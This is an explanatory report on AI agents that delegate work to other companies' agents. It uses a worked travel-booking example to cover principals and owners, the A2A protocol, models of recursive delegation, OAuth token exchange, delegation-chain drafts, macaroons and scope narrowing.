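# AI agents that delegate work to other parties' agents

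## What a delegation chain is and when it crosses between owners

A delegation chain is a sequence of AI agents in which each agent hands all or part of a task to the next. For example, a person might ask an assistant to arrange a trip, and the assistant might delegate to a travel agency's agent, which then delegates to an insurer's agent. Chains inside one company's system are already common in programming tools, where one agent splits a job among several copies of the same model. Chains that cross several companies are harder to describe, because their agents may answer to different people, keep their records private and work for parties whose interests conflict.

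The agents in this report are language models that run in a loop. Anthropic's post *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes how an agent plans a step, acts, checks the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs human input. Such a system has four parts. The model does the reasoning. The harness holds the model's instructions and guardrails, such as a rule never to submit an expense claim without confirmation. The tools let the agent use services such as email or payments, and the environment determines which files and systems it can access.

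*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An automated trading system follows a strategy that analysts wrote beforehand, whereas an agent decides how to act after it receives a goal. Someone who gives an agent a task therefore cannot tell in advance what it will do, including whether it will pass the task on.

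### Ana's trip

Ana asks her assistant, agent A, to book a trip for at most €1,200 and to ask her before paying anything non-refundable. Ana subscribes to A, which a company runs as a service. A engages B, a travel agency's agent, to put the trip together. B engages C, an insurer's agent, to arrange the travel insurance, and C passes Ana's papers to D, the insurer's own document-checking agent. A also rents a translation agent, T, to deal with a hotel that writes in a language Ana can't read. Another company runs T, but T serves only Ana.

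The chain is invented, but its first link is close to products already on sale. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists several. Pine AI negotiates bills and cancels subscriptions by phone for its users, and voice agents in the Qwen app and Honor's YOYO call restaurants to book tables. In these cases the agent talks to a person. Protocols such as Agent2Agent, a shared message format, let it communicate with another company's agent instead.

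### Principals, owners and handoffs

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its owner is the party that runs it and can change or stop it. Ana is A's principal, but the assistant company is its owner because the company can swap the model, rewrite the harness or switch A off, while Ana can do only what its settings allow her. The travel agency is both principal and owner of B, and the insurer is the principal and owner of C and D.

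Companies have a practical reason to record an agent's owner separately from the principal it is working for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for firms that deploy agents across organisational boundaries, recommends tying every agent's identity to a named owner who oversees its configuration. But if one agent serves several principals and the log doesn't record which one each task was for, investigators may identify the agent at fault without being able to tell which principal is accountable.

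B works on Ana's trip, using her dates and passport number, but she is its client rather than its principal. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's principal as the party it represents and its client as the party it serves. The paper is about agents that represent individual professionals, but the distinction also applies to companies. In its example, a software engineer's client may ask the engineer's agent for changes to the current piece of work, but cannot authorise it to read the engineer's private email. Similarly, Ana can tell B that she wants an aisle seat, but not to stop favouring the hotels that pay the agency a commission.

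Other authors use "principal" more broadly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, counts Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model (operators) and their users as three types of principal. When one instance of Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or user. *Bounded Agents* (2026) calls every member of the chain a principal, from the human to the last agent. This definition suits the paper's purpose of computing what each member may do, but it can't show where a chain passes between parties. Every handoff is from one principal to another, so C's use of D looks the same as B's use of C.

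A handoff, or hop, is the transfer of a task from one agent (the delegator) to another (the delegatee). Delegation depth is the number of handoffs on the longest path from the first agent to the one that acts. Ana's request to A does not count, because she is not an agent in this sense. A handoff is an ownership crossing if the delegator and delegatee have different owners, and a principal crossing if they act for different principals.

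| Handoff | Owners | Principals | Ownership crossing | Principal crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | assistant company, travel agency | Ana, travel agency | yes | yes |
| B to C | travel agency, insurer | travel agency, insurer | yes | yes |
| C to D | insurer, insurer | insurer, insurer | no | no |
| A to T | assistant company, translation company | Ana, Ana | yes | no |

The path A, B, C, D has depth 3, with two ownership crossings and two principal crossings. T hangs on a side branch of depth 1, which crosses owners but not principals. (Conventions differ by one: *Bounded Agents* numbers its chain from the human as zero, which makes D number four.)

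Limiting a delegation chain's depth may not control how often it crosses between owners. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorisation rules, includes an optional limit that lets a delegation propagate only up to a fixed length K. Suppose A sets K to 2, counting from its own handoff to B. The limit allows both handoffs between companies, from A to B and from B to C, but stops C from using D, a checker inside the insurer's own system.

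*MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating agents that belong to several principals, calls a session multi-principal when at least two independent principals each have an agent in it and none has authority over the others' agents. It names three differences from the single-principal case, all of which appear in Ana's trip. First, the insurer decides if C and D disagree about whether a passport is valid, but no one has the authority to settle a disagreement between A and B about whether a fare with a €150 change fee counts as non-refundable. Second, C can assume that D follows the insurer's policies, while A cannot assume the same of B. Third, the insurer holds the logs of both its agents, whereas each company on the path from A to C keeps only its own part of the record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes chains that cross four or five boundaries between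 owners, which no single organisation can reconstruct or verify alone.

T's case shows which of these problems come from ownership alone. Ana can settle a dispute between A and T because both act for her, but the translation company can still change T's model overnight, and it holds the logs. Ana's side loses control and sight of the work in an ownership crossing, and a principal crossing adds the possibility that the delegatee is pursuing a different goal.

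Research has mostly left these conditions out. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), existing benchmarks place one agent or a team in a single environment, working for one principal. The paper proposes a setup in which each agent has its own container, documents, tools and credentials, and the agents are connected only by a message channel. It shows this setup with two agents, each working for a different principal, which corresponds to A and B without the rest of the chain.

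### Asking, buying and empowering

Some messages between agents delegate nothing. If A asks B whether the agency sells rail tickets to Porto and B says yes, A has only made a query. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards body, Bucci and Lu define the exercise of authority by its effects. An agent exercises authority when it commits resources or changes the state of the systems around it, but not when it only analyses or recommends, however much it influences the decision.

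Buying a service does hand over a task. A commissions the trip, B arranges it through the agency's own accounts with airlines and hotels, and Ana pays. But B acts only on permissions the agency gave it.

Empowering means that A gives B the right to act in Ana's name, for example by charging her card, logging in to her airline account or accepting a car-hire contract as her. This is the fullest form of delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job, and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. The same people may do the same work whether A is buying from B or empowering it, so a useful test is whose permission the acting agent relies on. If B books with Ana's permission rather than the agency's, A has empowered B instead of buying something from it,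 and Ana is bound by B's mistakes.

Real requests can shift between the three. "Is Ana's passport valid for this trip?" is a query if B already has the entry rules and her expiry date. If someone has to obtain and examine the document, the question becomes a piece of work, which is how D enters the chain. A purchase often involves a little empowerment too, as when Ana buys a package from the agency and the agency then asks for permission to accept the airline's conditions on her behalf.

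### Authority, instructions and responsibility

Authority, instructions and responsibility can all pass along a delegation chain. Authority is what an agent is permitted to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. Instructions are what the principal wants, including any conditions. Responsibility is the duty to get the task done and to answer for it if it goes wrong. A careful delegator would pass on all three together, but nothing in the handoff guarantees this.

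Suppose A gives B a payment token that works up to €1,200 and does not mention non-refundable fares, and the agency's terms leave any loss with the customer. A has passed on authority to spend without passing on a fare restriction or responsibility for losses, so B can buy the cheapest non-refundable ticket without breaking any rule it has seen. Bucci and Lu describe the general problem that a credential can show that a system may perform a class of actions without recording the purposes and limits the person granting it had in mind. A could have issued a token that pays only for refundable fares. Narrowing authority at a handoff in this way is called attenuation.

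Now suppose A forwards Ana's request word for word and asks only for proposals. B then has her instructions, including her budget and her condition about refunds, but no authority to spend money and no obligation to arrange the trip.

Responsibility can move before any agent sends a message. The assistant company might have a standing contract under which the agency bears the loss whenever a booking is unusable. The contract covers Ana's trip even if A forgets to mention her conditions and gives B no right to pay for anything. In addition to the delegator and the delegate, who takes on the duty, *Overlaying Governance* uses the legal term "obligee" for the party entitled to the performance. Ana can be the obligee of a promise between two companies whose agents she has never dealt with.

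A log that records one of the three is therefore weak evidence about the other two. For example, proof that B held a valid token doesn't show what A told B, and neither fact determines who pays.

### Where the idea comes from

Chains of delegating machines are much older than language models. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a network of processors that assign tasks by bidding. A node with a task announces it with a short description, eligibility conditions, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. Idle nodes rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. The announcing node becomes the manager and picks a bidder as the contractor. In Smith's worked example, the nodes map vehicle traffic. Each sensor node bids to the nearest processing node, and processing nodes choose bidders that give them a well-spread set of sensors.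 Simple requests for information need no bidding, and a node that has the information replies directly.

Smith's network could build deep chains, because a contractor could split its task and put the parts out to tender in turn. These chains never crossed between owners, since all the nodes belonged to one problem solver and cooperated on one problem. A manager could even cancel a contract and have the contractor drop every outstanding subcontract with it. A, by contrast, can cancel only with B, and whether C's policy then lapses is for the agency and the insurer to settle.

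Sandholm (1993) took the protocol across company lines. His system, TRACONET, connected the dispatch centres of different haulage operations whose territories overlapped, with one agent for each centre. The agents traded deliveries on marginal cost. Write $c_{\text{rem}}(T)$ for what the first centre saves by dropping a set of deliveries $T$, and $c_{\text{add}}(T)$ for what the second spends by adding them to its routes. Both gain at any price $p$ with

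$$c_{\text{add}}(T) < p < c_{\text{rem}}(T).$$

An agent could also pass on deliveries it had received from others, so one delivery might go through several companies. Each agent looked after its own centre's costs, so these handoffs were principal crossings as well as ownership crossings. The agents passed along a delivery and a price, which leave much less to interpretation than an instruction such as "ask me before paying anything non-refundable".

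A few years later, Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) argued in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* that the notion of an agent rests on acting "on behalf of" someone and therefore needs an account of delegation. They listed the possibility of subdelegating as one dimension of delegation. Their *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* gave a more detailed account a year later. Delegation is weak when the client counts on something the other agent will do anyway, as A might count on an airline to announce its delays. It is strict when the other agent knows of the reliance and commits itself.

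They also distinguished closed tasks, which the client specifies completely ("book this flight"), from open ones, which state only the result ("get Ana to Porto by Friday"). Open tasks are useful because the contractor often knows things the client does not. But when each contractor sees only its own part and each client leaves the method open, the agents can carry out a plan that nobody knows in full. In Ana's chain, for example, C has no need to know her budget, and A may never learn that D exists.

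Falcone and Castelfranchi left out agents with goals of their own. The conflicts they studied arise when a contractor tries to help more than the client asked, or in a different way. B falls outside their theory because it has a sale to make for the travel agency.

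## How an agent finds and engages another party's agent

Before A can hand Ana's trip to the travel agency, it has to find an agent there, learn how to reach it and agree on a format for the request and the result. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for doing this. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer's guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's site, Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM merged a protocol of its own into A2A in August, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026.

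### One engagement, step by step

The agency publishes an Agent Card for B, usually at a fixed address on its website. The card lists B's name and provider, the addresses where other agents can reach it, how callers must identify themselves, and B's skills. Under the A2A specification, a skill has a name, a description, tags and perhaps some example requests, such as "four nights in Porto for under €1,000". The agency can sign the card so that A can detect tampering and confirm where the card came from, but A's owner still has to decide whether to trust the agency.

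A then identifies itself. The card names the type of login, but A obtains its credentials outside the protocol and sends them with every request. B must check them each time before applying the agency's own rules about what A may ask for. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from an open project that builds identity tools for agents, notes that someone normally has to register each calling agent in advance with each partner's login system. So A may be able to read any agency's card but hire only the few agencies where its owner has an account.

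Next, A sends a message made of text, files, links or structured data. Ana's dates, her budget and her condition about non-refundable payments could go in as ordinary text. The message also carries identifiers, optional metadata and a role, which marks the sender as "user" even when the sender is another company's agent. The message has no standard field for the principal A is acting for, the skill A is requesting or the number of earlier handoffs.

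B can answer a simple question, such as whether the agency sells rail tickets to Porto, with a message. For a longer job, B opens a task with an identifier that B generates and a state that changes as the work proceeds.

| State of B's task | What it might mean for Ana's trip |
|---|---|
| Submitted | B has acknowledged the request |
| Working | B is comparing flights |
| Input required | B needs to know which airport Ana prefers |
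| Authorization required | B has found a fare it needs permission to buy |
| Completed | B has booked the trip |
| Failed | The airline's booking system returned an error |
| Canceled | Ana changed her mind and B stopped in time |
| Rejected | The agency doesn't sell trips to Porto |

A ninth value stands for an unknown state. Completed, failed, canceled and rejected are final states, and a task in any of them accepts no further messages. So if Ana wants a later flight after B has finished, A has to open a new task. A can also ask B to cancel a running task, and B has to try but doesn't have to succeed.

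B returns the result as an artifact, here an itinerary with booking references. The specification separates artifacts from messages, which "MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information". A may miss some of B's updates if it loses its connection, and B decides which messages to keep in the task's history. If B mentions in an update that the hotel is non-refundable, the itinerary could reach Ana without that warning.

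### What the protocol hides

A2A treats agents as opaque, meaning that an agent doesn't have to show others its model, tools, memory or plans. Agents work together using only the skills they declare and the information they exchange. The agency can therefore keep its supplier contracts and hotel rankings private, and the assistant company doesn't have to adapt A to every partner's internal software.

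Opacity also hides the rest of the chain. When B engages C, it becomes the client in a separate task with an identifier that C generates, and B need not mention that task in its task with A. A sees "working" whether B is searching the agency's database or waiting for an insurer whose agent is waiting for D, so as far as A can tell, the chain has a depth of 1. B could volunteer the information, or the companies could agree on an extension (an optional set of extra fields) to record it, but version 1.0 requires neither. If Ana wants only companies in the EU to handle her passport, A has to tell B so in words and rely on B to pass it on.

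### Asking for permission up the chain

An agent may discover partway through a task that it needs permission it does not have. Suppose the insurer will cover an existing illness only if C can read Ana's medical record. C moves its task to "authorization required" and explains what it needs. B can't consent on Ana's behalf, so it moves its own task with A to the same state, and A asks Ana. If she agrees, C should receive the resulting credential directly over a secure channel, because agents that relay a credential may be able to read it. C can then resume work without waiting for a message from B.

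The specification allows this relay but doesn't require it. An agent that receives such a request may also negotiate, refuse, ask another person or service, or grant the permission itself. AGNTCY describes the request as moving up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide, but that happens only if every agent along the way passes it on. For instance, B could ask the agency's staff to approve a fare without A ever knowing about the request.

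It is also unclear what Ana has agreed to. Version 1.0 leaves authorization logic to each implementation. AGNTCY quotes a newer working draft, which says explicitly that the protocol does not define a permission's scope, form or duration, or how to revoke it. Under the draft, an agent must not treat the pause itself as permission, or assume that a credential it obtained during the pause covers later messages in the same task. Ghumare attributes these two rules to version 1.0, whereas AGNTCY attributes them to the draft.

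Ana's approval might therefore let C read one document once, or request anything from her doctor until the policy ends. It might let C show the record to D, and it might stay valid after she cancels the trip. The draft leaves these questions to the agent's implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension, so the assistant company, the agency and the insurer in Ana's chain could each have answered them differently.

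AGNTCY works through a similar request in a company's computer systems. An engineer asks an agent to find out why an online checkout is slow and to fix it if that is safe. The agent engages a specialist agent, which asks for approval to restart the payments service. The request goes back up to the engineer, who sees the proposed restart alongside her original goal. AGNTCY counts five of the nine steps as working with existing tools. The others need a way for the caller to declare the operation it wants, a link between the company's approval system and A2A's pause, and a format for the permission that comes back. Without the declaration, nothing is enforced at the handoff between the two agents, and the first check happens when the specialist tries to use a tool. AGNTCY has an interest in pointing out the gap because it is developing these pieces, but the specification's list of message fields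 confirms that none of them names an operation.

The "authorization required" state predates version 1.0, although AGNTCY also describes it as new in that version. A 2025 version of the A2A specification covered agents that need extra credentials partway through a task. Documentation from MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, shows the state in the pre-1.0 message format. In MuleSoft's example, the client puts its access token inside the message, which version 1.0 advises against unless the parties have agreed to it.

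### Choosing among offers

A2A specifies how A contacts an agency but not which one to contact. Ghumare notes that the protocol has no standard registry of agents and no shared vocabulary for skills. Two agencies may both list "flexible flights" and mean different things by it. A's owner has to write its own matching rules or let the model choose from descriptions that the sellers wrote.

Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested how models make such choices in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by simulating a market in which assistant agents for 100 customers bought services from agents for 300 competing businesses. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when the search system gave them ideal results, and performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable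 to a business as a better offer. An agency competing for A's custom would therefore have an incentive to reply before checking the price of insurance. The simulated businesses provided their services themselves, so the experiment covers single handoffs between two owners and not chains.

### When the chosen agent may delegate again

The choice becomes harder if the agency will pass the work on, because A then also depends on whomever the agency chooses. Oren (2023), in *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation*, treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem. The term refers to a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payout rates, who has to divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that are largely untested. In recursive delegation, some of the options are agents that will go on to choose other agents.

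Suppose A is choosing between two agencies, Norte and Sol. Norte can buy tickets through broker K, who succeeds 50% of the time, or broker L, who succeeds 90% of the time. Sol always uses broker M, who succeeds 70% of the time. A doesn't know these rates. It tries Norte, which uses K and fails, and then Sol, which succeeds. If A always picks the agency with the better record, it will stay with Sol forever, because Norte's record stays at zero. A then gets about 70 successful bookings per 100, when it could have had about 90 if it had used Norte and Norte had used L.

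Oren's solution is to estimate success rates for the agents that carry out the work and then pass the estimates back up the chain. An agent $x$ that delegates is worth as much as the best agent $y$ it can delegate to:

$$V(x)=\max_y V(y).$$

One way to use this is Thompson sampling. A draws a plausible success rate for each option at random, given what it has seen so far, and picks the option with the highest draw. Say that A begins by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If it keeps records only for the agencies, the probability that it tries Norte next is

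$$1-\int_0^1 (2x-x^2)\,2x\,dx=\tfrac{1}{6}.$$

Here $2x$ is the density of Sol's success rate after one success, and $2x-x^2$ is the probability that Norte's rate is below $x$ after one failure. If A keeps records for the brokers instead, K has the failure, M has the success and L is untested, with probability $x$ of a rate below $x$. The probability of trying Norte rises to

$$1-\int_0^1 x\,(2x-x^2)\,2x\,dx=\tfrac{2}{5}.$$

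A is more than twice as likely to give Norte another chance because it knows Norte has an option neither of them has tried.

This reasoning assumes that Norte will use the better broker once someone has identified it. If K pays Norte a commission and L doesn't, Norte may keep using K, in which case A was right to prefer Sol. With these numbers, Norte is the better choice only if it sends more than half of its bookings to L. Oren's agents can also see the whole network, including who could delegate to whom, whereas A might not know under A2A that K and L exist.

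Oren compared four bandit algorithms with versions adapted to chains, mostly on random networks of 10, 20 or 50 simulated agents, and measured regret, the shortfall from always making the best choice. Thompson sampling gained from the adaptation at every network size, and it kept performing well when Oren doubled the probability of a link between agents. An algorithm that usually picks the agent with the best record but sometimes picks at random hardly changed. UCB1, which gives a bonus to agents with little history, got worse, apparently because it spent too long exploring. A UCB1 variant with a different measure of uncertainty improved with 20 agents, but with 50 the adapted version was still behind the original after 20,000 rounds. The adaptation made almost no difference where agents had few choices.

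The bandit model describes the choice from A's position. *Delegating via Quitting Games* (Afanador, Oren and Baptista, 2018) instead models a chain in which every agent decides whether to do the task or delegate it. In a quitting game, each player either continues or quits, and the players collect their payoffs once somebody quits. Here, continuing means delegating again and quitting means doing the task, so the chain grows until some agent expects to do at least as well by working as by delegating.

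The best choice for that agent may not be the best choice for Ana. For example, Norte might earn €100 for each successful booking and have an 80% chance of success if it makes the booking itself. Using L would raise the chance to 90%, but L charges €15 per attempt. Norte would expect to earn €80 by doing the work itself and €75 by using L, so it would do the work itself, and Ana would have an 80% chance of getting her booking instead of 90%.

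In 100 simulated runs of 1,000 trials each, the quitting game ended with a 93.1% probability of success, while Afanador and colleagues' three comparison bandit methods reached between 89.6% and 91.0%. The game's average regret was 7.1, compared with 20.9 for the best of the others. However, the bandit methods ran on networks modelled on the game's own final state, with five neighbours per agent and at most four levels of delegation, while the game began with no limit on the length of its chain. This setup may explain part of the gap in success probability. The agents in both papers are also simple decision rules rather than language models, and Oren's tasks can only succeed or fail.

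All these methods need a way to update an agent's record after a chain succeeds or fails. According to Oren's summary, *Sub-delegation and trust* (Burnett and Oren, 2012) examines how an agent's position in the chain should affect how much trust it gains or loses. Suppose Norte sends ten bookings to K, of which five succeed, and ten to L, of which nine succeed. If every result counts fully towards the agency's record, that record is 14 out of 20, or 70%. This is no better than Sol's rate, even though Norte could reach 90% by dropping K. If only the brokers' records change, A learns which broker is better, but Norte's record doesn't suffer for having used K half the time. A rule based on position would divide the blame between the broker that failed and the agency that picked it.

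Such a rule works only if A knows who held which position. Oren raises the possibility that an agent will take credit for a success without revealing who did the work, and blame its delegatee when something goes wrong. An opaque agency can do both. Unless Norte names its brokers, A can rate only Norte, and can't tell whether a failure came from a bad choice of broker or from bad luck.

### How common these chains are

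Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A and that the public code repository for its specification has about 25,000 stars, a kind of bookmark. Amazon's cloud division, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow were founding members of the project when it moved to the Linux Foundation. The counts of supporters and stars measure backing and developers' interest, not the number of tasks delegated. A company that supports A2A may use it only between its own departments.

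Longer chains would be hard to count even with the companies' help, because each company holds only its own part of the record. A2A doesn't require agents to pass on a shared identifier for all the tasks in a chain, so the logs may not show that three handoffs belonged to one trip. This evidence is not enough to tell how common chains like Ana's are.

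## How authority is passed along and limited

B can't change Ana's flight unless the airline's system accepts its requests. The simplest arrangement is for the agency to give B one credential that covers every booking the agency has made. When Ana wants an aisle seat, B uses that credential to change her booking. But the credential also covers cancellations. If a stranger's agent sends B Ana's booking reference and asks it to cancel the flight, the airline would see only a valid request from the agency and couldn't tell whether B was acting for Ana or for the stranger.

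B is then a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norman Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that kept usage statistics in a protected directory. The compiler had permission to write to that directory, which also held the billing file. A user told it to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

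The remedy is to put Ana's name on the request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two ways to do this. In impersonation, B gets a token that identifies its holder as Ana. The airline can then restrict B to her bookings, but it can't tell B from Ana. In delegation, the token identifies both of them, so the airline knows that B is acting for Ana. Either way, a token that B obtained for the stranger wouldn't let B cancel Ana's flight.

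### Recording the chain in a token

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may access your account. If you agree, an authorization server issues the app a token, which the app presents with each request. Token exchange lets an app or agent trade one token for another. The app or agent must send a token that identifies the party it is acting for, and it may add a second token that identifies the party that will act. It can also request specific permissions (the scope) and specify where the new token will be used. The server checks the tokens it receives, applies its own policy and issues a new one.

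Suppose Ana has agreed to let C read her medical record. A exchanges its token for one that B can use, and B exchanges that for one that C can use at Ana's clinic. The main fields of C's token might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://clinic.example",
  "scope": "record:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-c",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-b",
      "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
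    }
  }
}
```

The first line identifies Ana as the person whose authority the token carries, and the second identifies the clinic as the service that should accept it. The outermost "act" entry is the current actor, C. The entries nested inside it are the earlier actors, from B back to A.

Under RFC 8693, a service must base its access decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the clinic stopped trusting the travel agency after a data leak, it could record that C's request had come through B, but it couldn't refuse the request for that reason. The authorization server has to make that check earlier, when it decides whether to issue the token. Ana's original token can help by including a "may_act" field, which identifies who may act for her.

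The nested entries identify only the agents, so they can't show that A had permission to read Ana's whole record while C may read only one page. *Bounded Agents* points out that recording a chain of delegation doesn't narrow the authority passed along it. A careless request can even produce more access than anyone wanted, because a token carries every requested permission at every requested service. If A asks for "read" and "pay" at both the clinic and the airline, it is also asking for permission to pay at the clinic.

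### Crossing into another company's system

C's token depends on an authorization server that everyone in the chain trusts. In practice, the assistant company, the agency and the insurer are likely to run their own servers, each issuing tokens for its own company's systems (its trust domain). *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent in one domain can get access to another. Getting A access to the agency's booking service takes six steps.

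1. A finds the agency's authorization server.
2. A sends its token to the assistant company's server and asks for a grant addressed to the agency's server.
3. The assistant company's server signs the grant and returns it.
4. A presents the grant to the agency's server.
5. The agency's server checks the signature and issues an access token.
6. A uses the access token at the booking service.

Step 5 works only if the agency already trusts the assistant company's signing key. B would repeat the procedure to reach the insurer's systems, so the agency and the insurer need a similar relationship. The draft recommends addressing each grant to a single server. Otherwise the agency's server could present the grant it received from A to the insurer's server.

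Both servers can rewrite the information that crosses the boundary. They might replace Ana's username at one company with her username at the other, or remove details that the second company doesn't need. In the draft's example, a bank tells a payment company a customer's transaction limit but not that she has a premium account. The servers can also narrow the permissions, and they have to check that the client isn't requesting more access than its existing token allows.

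The draft says only that the parties that issue and interpret a claim should agree on its meaning. It doesn't define a format for the rewritten information. The assistant company and the agency might agree that "book" excludes non-refundable fares, but the insurer wasn't part of that agreement and could interpret the word differently. By August 2026 the draft was in the publication queue of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards.

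### Signing each handoff

A newer IETF draft, *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), would record what each agent handed over as well as who the agents were. It would add a list of handoffs to the token, with the latest first. Each record gives the delegator, the delegatee and the time. It can also include the scope, a more detailed policy, a summary for human readers and a reference to Ana's original consent.

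The authorization server has to sign every record, and the draft recommends that the delegator sign it as well. With both signatures, a compromised server can't invent a handoff from A to B, and A can't later deny a real one. C can't hide B's involvement by deleting a record, because the server's signature on the token covers the whole list.

Earlier agents affect access under this proposal. The clinic checks that the recipient in each record is the delegator in the next one and that the scope never grows. If someone has revoked B's identity, the clinic must reject C's token, even though B is no longer acting.

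Checking scopes is easy when they are lists of permissions, since "read" is plainly narrower than "read and write". Detailed policies are harder to compare, and for some policy languages no program can compare them in every case. The draft therefore lets a server in the next domain rely on the previous server's signature instead of comparing the policies itself. A mistake can easily get through, as one of the draft's examples shows. The first agent's policy for the second allows only actions labelled "cart_op", while the second agent's policy for the third allows an action labelled "inventory_check". Read literally, the second policy isn't narrower than the first, because no action satisfies both.

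The server can also stop and ask Ana for approval. The draft advises this when she hasn't authorised the receiving agent before, when the operation is risky, or when a handoff crosses into another trust domain without a prior agreement. She would see which agent would receive the authority, what it could do and whether it belongs to another domain, which is more than A2A's "authorization required" state specifies.

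When records come from several companies, the clinic has to decide whose signatures to trust. In one part of the draft, the clinic verifies each record with the key of the server that first signed it, so it needs the assistant company's key even if the two have never dealt with each other. In another part, each new domain re-signs the earlier records. The clinic then needs only one key, but it has to rely on the last server for an accurate record of everything that happened before. If A has signed its own handoff, the clinic can check that signature separately, provided it can find A's public key.

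The list also shows who does business with whom, which the agency may want to keep from its competitors. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers six variants, including some that disclose the full path, part of it or only the current actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a third approach, a common way to describe actors in several kinds of token. All three are early drafts, and Liu and colleagues' draft expires on 8 December 2026 unless they renew it.

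None of these records would show Ana's whole chain. They follow authority that started with her, but B might buy her insurance through the agency's own account with the insurer. That purchase wouldn't use any token of Ana's, so a list that begins with her consent would end at B. Even if the token a service receives records only one handoff, more than two agents may be working on the task.

### Narrowing a credential without its issuer

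Token exchange involves an authorization server at every handoff. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a credential for cloud services that its holder can narrow without involving the server. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. Any holder can add a caveat, but nobody can remove one.

The signature relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Someone with the key can compute the code easily, but the code doesn't reveal the key. Suppose Ana's card company has a secret key $K$ and gives A a macaroon with the identifier $\text{id}$ and the caveat $c_1$, "each payment is at most €1,200". Before passing it to B, A adds $c_2$, "the payee is an airline or a hotel". The signatures are

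$$s_0=\mathrm{HMAC}(K,\text{id}),\qquad s_1=\mathrm{HMAC}(s_0,c_1),\qquad s_2=\mathrm{HMAC}(s_1,c_2).$$

Each signature serves as the key for the next. A received $s_1$ from the card company, which is all it needs to compute $s_2$. A sends B the identifier, both caveats and $s_2$, but keeps $s_1$. B can add a third caveat by using $s_2$ as a key. B can't remove A's caveat because it would need $s_1$, which it can't compute from $s_2$.

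When B tries to pay, the card company recomputes the chain from $K$ and compares the result with the signature B sent. It then checks that the payment satisfies every caveat. B can't raise the limit by adding "each payment is at most €5,000", because the €1,200 caveat still applies.

A caveat is useful only if someone can check it. The card company knows the payee and the amount, but it may not know whether a fare is refundable. For such cases, a macaroon can carry a third-party caveat, which requires proof from another service. A could add a caveat requiring fresh proof from an approval service that Ana has agreed to this payment. B would have to get the proof and send it with the macaroon, so Ana's instruction to ask before paying would no longer depend on B remembering it.

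Only the card company can verify a macaroon, which is a weakness when agents from different companies work together. B can't tell whether A has sent it a genuine macaroon until it tries to pay. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that older systems based on public-key certificates could express the same restrictions, and they claim no real advantage for macaroons except efficiency and ease of adoption. However, Madden (2024), in a slide presentation, lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them.

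Biscuit, an open-source token format, uses public-key signatures instead. A Biscuit token is a sequence of blocks. The first block grants rights, and later blocks can only restrict them. Each block contains a public key, and the token's holder has the private key that matches the latest one. To narrow the token, A adds a block with further restrictions and a new public key, signs it with its current private key, and gives B the token with only the new private key. Anyone who knows the issuer's public key can check the whole sequence, so the agency could examine A's token before B starts work.

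Because the issuer isn't involved in a handoff, the card company doesn't learn about it until somebody tries to pay, and can't refuse it in advance. The macaroon also doesn't identify the agents it has passed through unless a caveat does. It is a bearer credential, so a thief could use it as easily as B could. A can reduce that risk with a caveat that ties the macaroon to a particular network address or device.

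### Shrinking scopes and shared budgets

Macaroons leave it to each agent to add restrictions. *Bounded Agents* instead has trusted infrastructure calculate what each agent may do. A scope $S=(R,A,D,X)$ lists the permitted resources, the permitted types of action, the permitted classes of data and the prohibited combinations of actions. At each handoff, the infrastructure takes the meet of the scope the delegator holds and the scope that goes with the delegatee's role:

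$$S(p_i)=S(p_{i-1})\sqcap S_{\text{role}}(p_i).$$

The meet keeps the permissions that both scopes contain and the prohibitions that either contains:

$$\begin{aligned}R&=R_{\text{held}}\cap R_{\text{role}}, & A&=A_{\text{held}}\cap A_{\text{role}},\\ D&=D_{\text{held}}\cap D_{\text{role}}, & X&=X_{\text{held}}\cup X_{\text{role}}.\end{aligned}$$

Suppose A may search, book and pay at airlines, hotels and the clinic, and B's role as travel agent allows searching, booking and cancelling at airlines, hotels and car-hire firms. B may then search and book at airlines and hotels. It can't pay or use the clinic because its role doesn't allow either, and it can't cancel or use car-hire firms because A can't.

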